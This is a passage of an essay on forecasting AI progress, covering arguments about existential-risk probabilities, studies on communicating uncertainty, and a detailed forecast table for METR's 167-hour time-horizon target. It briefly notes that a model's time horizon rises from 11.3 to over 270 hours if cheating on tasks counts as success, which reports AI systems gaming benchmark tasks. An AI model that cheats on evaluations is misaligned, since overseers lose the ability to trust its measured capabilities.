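The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability can rest on how often similar things have happened, on a theory that yields the number, or on personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and nobody can check how good they are at judging something so rare. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that imposes costly restrictions because of such a number can't justify them to people who reasonably disagree.

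This argument is persuasive for forecasts of extinction. It applies less to forecasts of AI capabilities, because people can score a forecast of next year's time horizon within a year. A forecast of AGI by 2060 is closer to the extinction case, since nobody has a track record at that lead time. Still, a government that puts off preparations because AGI seems unlikely this decade has used a probability, even if no one wrote it down. It would do better to write down a rough range and choose policies that make sense across it.

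The most useful forecasts give a probability distribution for targets that someone can score within a few years, and scenarios with rough probabilities for the consequences. Precise percentages for distant or unprecedented events add little, and forecasters who publish them should say that no track record supports them.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that readers will trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on subjects such as migration and global warming. Stating the uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers. However, the experiments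 tested uncertain facts about the present, and stating uncertainty could affect trust in forecasts differently.

In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, 2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. They were also less discouraged when forecasts were less accurate. Advice on what to do didn't help on its own, but combining it with the probability worked best.

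That is encouraging for AI forecasters, with the large caveat that Joslyn and LeClerc's participants made many decisions and soon learned what the weather had done. A minister who reads an AGI forecast makes one decision and may wait ten years to learn the result.

Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which defines terms such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

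AI companies rarely define their terms. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear what probability Anthropic meant. The company's phrase "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but some of its other statements suggest otherwise.

### One claim, written out in full

In April 2026 Lee wrote that if task lengths kept doubling every six or seven months, AI would complete month-long tasks in 2028. A headline would probably leave out the assumed pace and keep only "AI will complete month-long tasks in 2028".

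That version doesn't settle whether the event has already happened. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 was above 270 hours, well past one working month (167 hours). Under METR's standard rule, it was 11.3 hours.

The table restates the claim as a complete forecast, which mixes three dates from earlier calculations using illustrative weights and spreads. Each method's waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, with a σ of 0.6 for the recent trend and 0.4 for the other two.

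| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Date | 21 November 2026, with the next review on 21 February 2027 |
| Data cut-off | METR's update of 20 November 2026. The starting level is Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the January suite |
| Target | The first public AI system to which METR gives a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours on its November 2026 suite, with cheating counted as failure |
| Conditions | No government or company deliberately delays training or release for long enough to affect the date |
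| Distribution | 10% by the end of February 2027, 50% by the end of August 2027, 90% by September 2030. The chance by the end of 2027 is 62% |
| Method weights | 65% on the recent trend (doubling every 3.6 months, median May 2027), 25% on the long-run trend (every 207 days, September 2028), 10% on the input-based forecast with slower compute growth (2033) |
| Main sensitivity | Moving 25 points of weight from the recent trend to the long-run trend delays the median to April 2028 |
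| Triggers for revision | No public model above 60 hours by the end of March 2027, a new METR doubling time outside 2.5 to 5 months, or any change to the suite or the scoring of cheating |

The 60-hour trigger works because the two trends soon diverge. By the end of March 2027, the recent trend implies a horizon of about 120 hours, and the long-run trend implies about 28. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying plans to observable signs of this kind, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself.

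The weakest entry is the starting level, because it comes from an older task suite than the one in the target. If the same model scored half as high on the new tasks, the date forecast from the recent trend would be 3.6 months later. The target is also narrower than the headline, because Kinniment and colleagues could measure a 167-hour horizon while AI still failed at most month-long projects inside a company. Naam is concerned about this gap.

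A newspaper won't print eight rows, but it can report the forecast in one sentence: "As of 21 November 2026, there is about a 60% chance that a public AI model will reach a one-month time horizon on METR's software tests by the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development."
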